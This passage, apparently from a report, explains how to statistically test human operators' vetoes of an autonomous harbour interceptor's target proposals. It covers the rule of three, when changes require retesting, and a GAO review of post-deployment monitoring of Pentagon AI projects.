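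The team should set the passing scores before the test begins. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept 34 correct vetoes out of 40 just because that is what the operators achieved.

### The rule of three

Suppose the operators face 300 wrong proposals and veto every one. The true rate of missed vetoes might still be above zero, because the test may have been lucky. If the chance of a miss on each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, then

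chance of no misses in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a perfect result less than one time in 20, which is the usual basis for ruling it out with 95% confidence. For small rates, solving the equation for a 5% chance gives a simple approximation known as the rule of three:

upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ number of trials without a miss

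| Trials without a miss | Upper limit, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Only trials in which the operator should have stopped the machine count towards the total, because trials in which the machine's proposal was correct provide no evidence about missed vetoes. The rule applies only when there are no misses. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

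The 300 trials have to be independent, which is difficult to arrange with a small crew. If ten operators each face 30 planted errors, the results from any one operator will tend to be similar. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between results from the same operator. If *r* is 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%. More operators with fewer trials each would give stronger evidence for the same simulator time.

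The limit on the miss rate applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred vetoes without a miss, with four boats in clear weather, do not establish a limit for ten boats in the rain. If the team divides the 300 trials equally among the five conditions and sees no misses, it can claim only that the miss rate in each is below about 5%. Long watches take the most time to test, because an eight-hour watch with one planted error yields one trial. Thirty such watches take 240 hours, and even without a miss, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

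Whether a limit of 1% is low enough depends on how often the software raises false alarms. In the open harbour it raised about 20 for every 1,000 contacts. If operators let 1% of those become attacks, the interceptor would attack roughly one harmless boat for every 5,000 contacts. A busy harbour might see that many contacts in a few weeks, so the commander could reasonably demand a much lower limit or fewer false alarms.

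### Changes that call for another test

A result stops being reliable evidence when somebody changes the conditions that produced it. For the harbour, the test team should repeat the relevant trials after a significant change to any of the following:

- the classifier, its training data or the targets it may propose
- the radar, the cameras or the layout of the console
- the delay on the radio link, or the time the interceptor needs to turn away
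- the mode, the default when the operator does nothing, or the effect of any command
- the permitted area, the traffic, the weather or the enemy's tactics
- the number of boats or interceptors per operator, the length of watches or the training

Some of these changes also need new approval under the rules on autonomous weapons. But a change too small for senior review can still alter what operators do, as the Patriot standby procedure did without any new hardware. The team does not need to repeat every test after each change. A slower radio link requires new trials of cancellation and link loss, while a retrained classifier requires trials with planted errors based on the new version's mistakes.

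Somebody must first notice the change, which requires monitoring the system after it enters service. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, reviewed how the Pentagon applies its guidance on responsible AI. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the respondents as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies.

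| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Would continuous monitoring of outputs follow deployment? | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The six that had identified risks may be no worse off than the other four. An office may report no risks because its system is safe or because it hasn't looked, and most systems that recognise targets have some risks. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying for operator control, because an office that doesn't monitor a system after deployment may not find out that its tests are out of date. But the review's director told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their offices may still have had time to arrange monitoring.

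GAO chose ten projects from a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and it cautions that the sample cannot represent the rest. Some of the projects were not weapons. The review is therefore evidence that gaps exist, but it does not support an estimate that 30% of military AI will go unmonitored.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force described a lack of transparency in the data, algorithms or characteristics of its industry partners' proprietary models. A harbour unit that buys its classifier on such terms might not learn that the supplier has retrained it, and so might not know to retest it. The contract should require the supplier to announce every update and describe what has changed.

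The Pentagon has few central staff to help with such work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised positions by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the outlet that human judgement over a military AI system depends on understanding the system's operating boundaries, gained through development, testing and training.

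The harbour commander could keep checking those boundaries by planting 25 errors a month in drills with the interceptor disarmed. If operators still missed only 1% of errors, they would miss two or more in about 3% of months. Two misses in one month would therefore be a good reason to suspend any mode in which the interceptor can launch without consent, and to find out what had changed.
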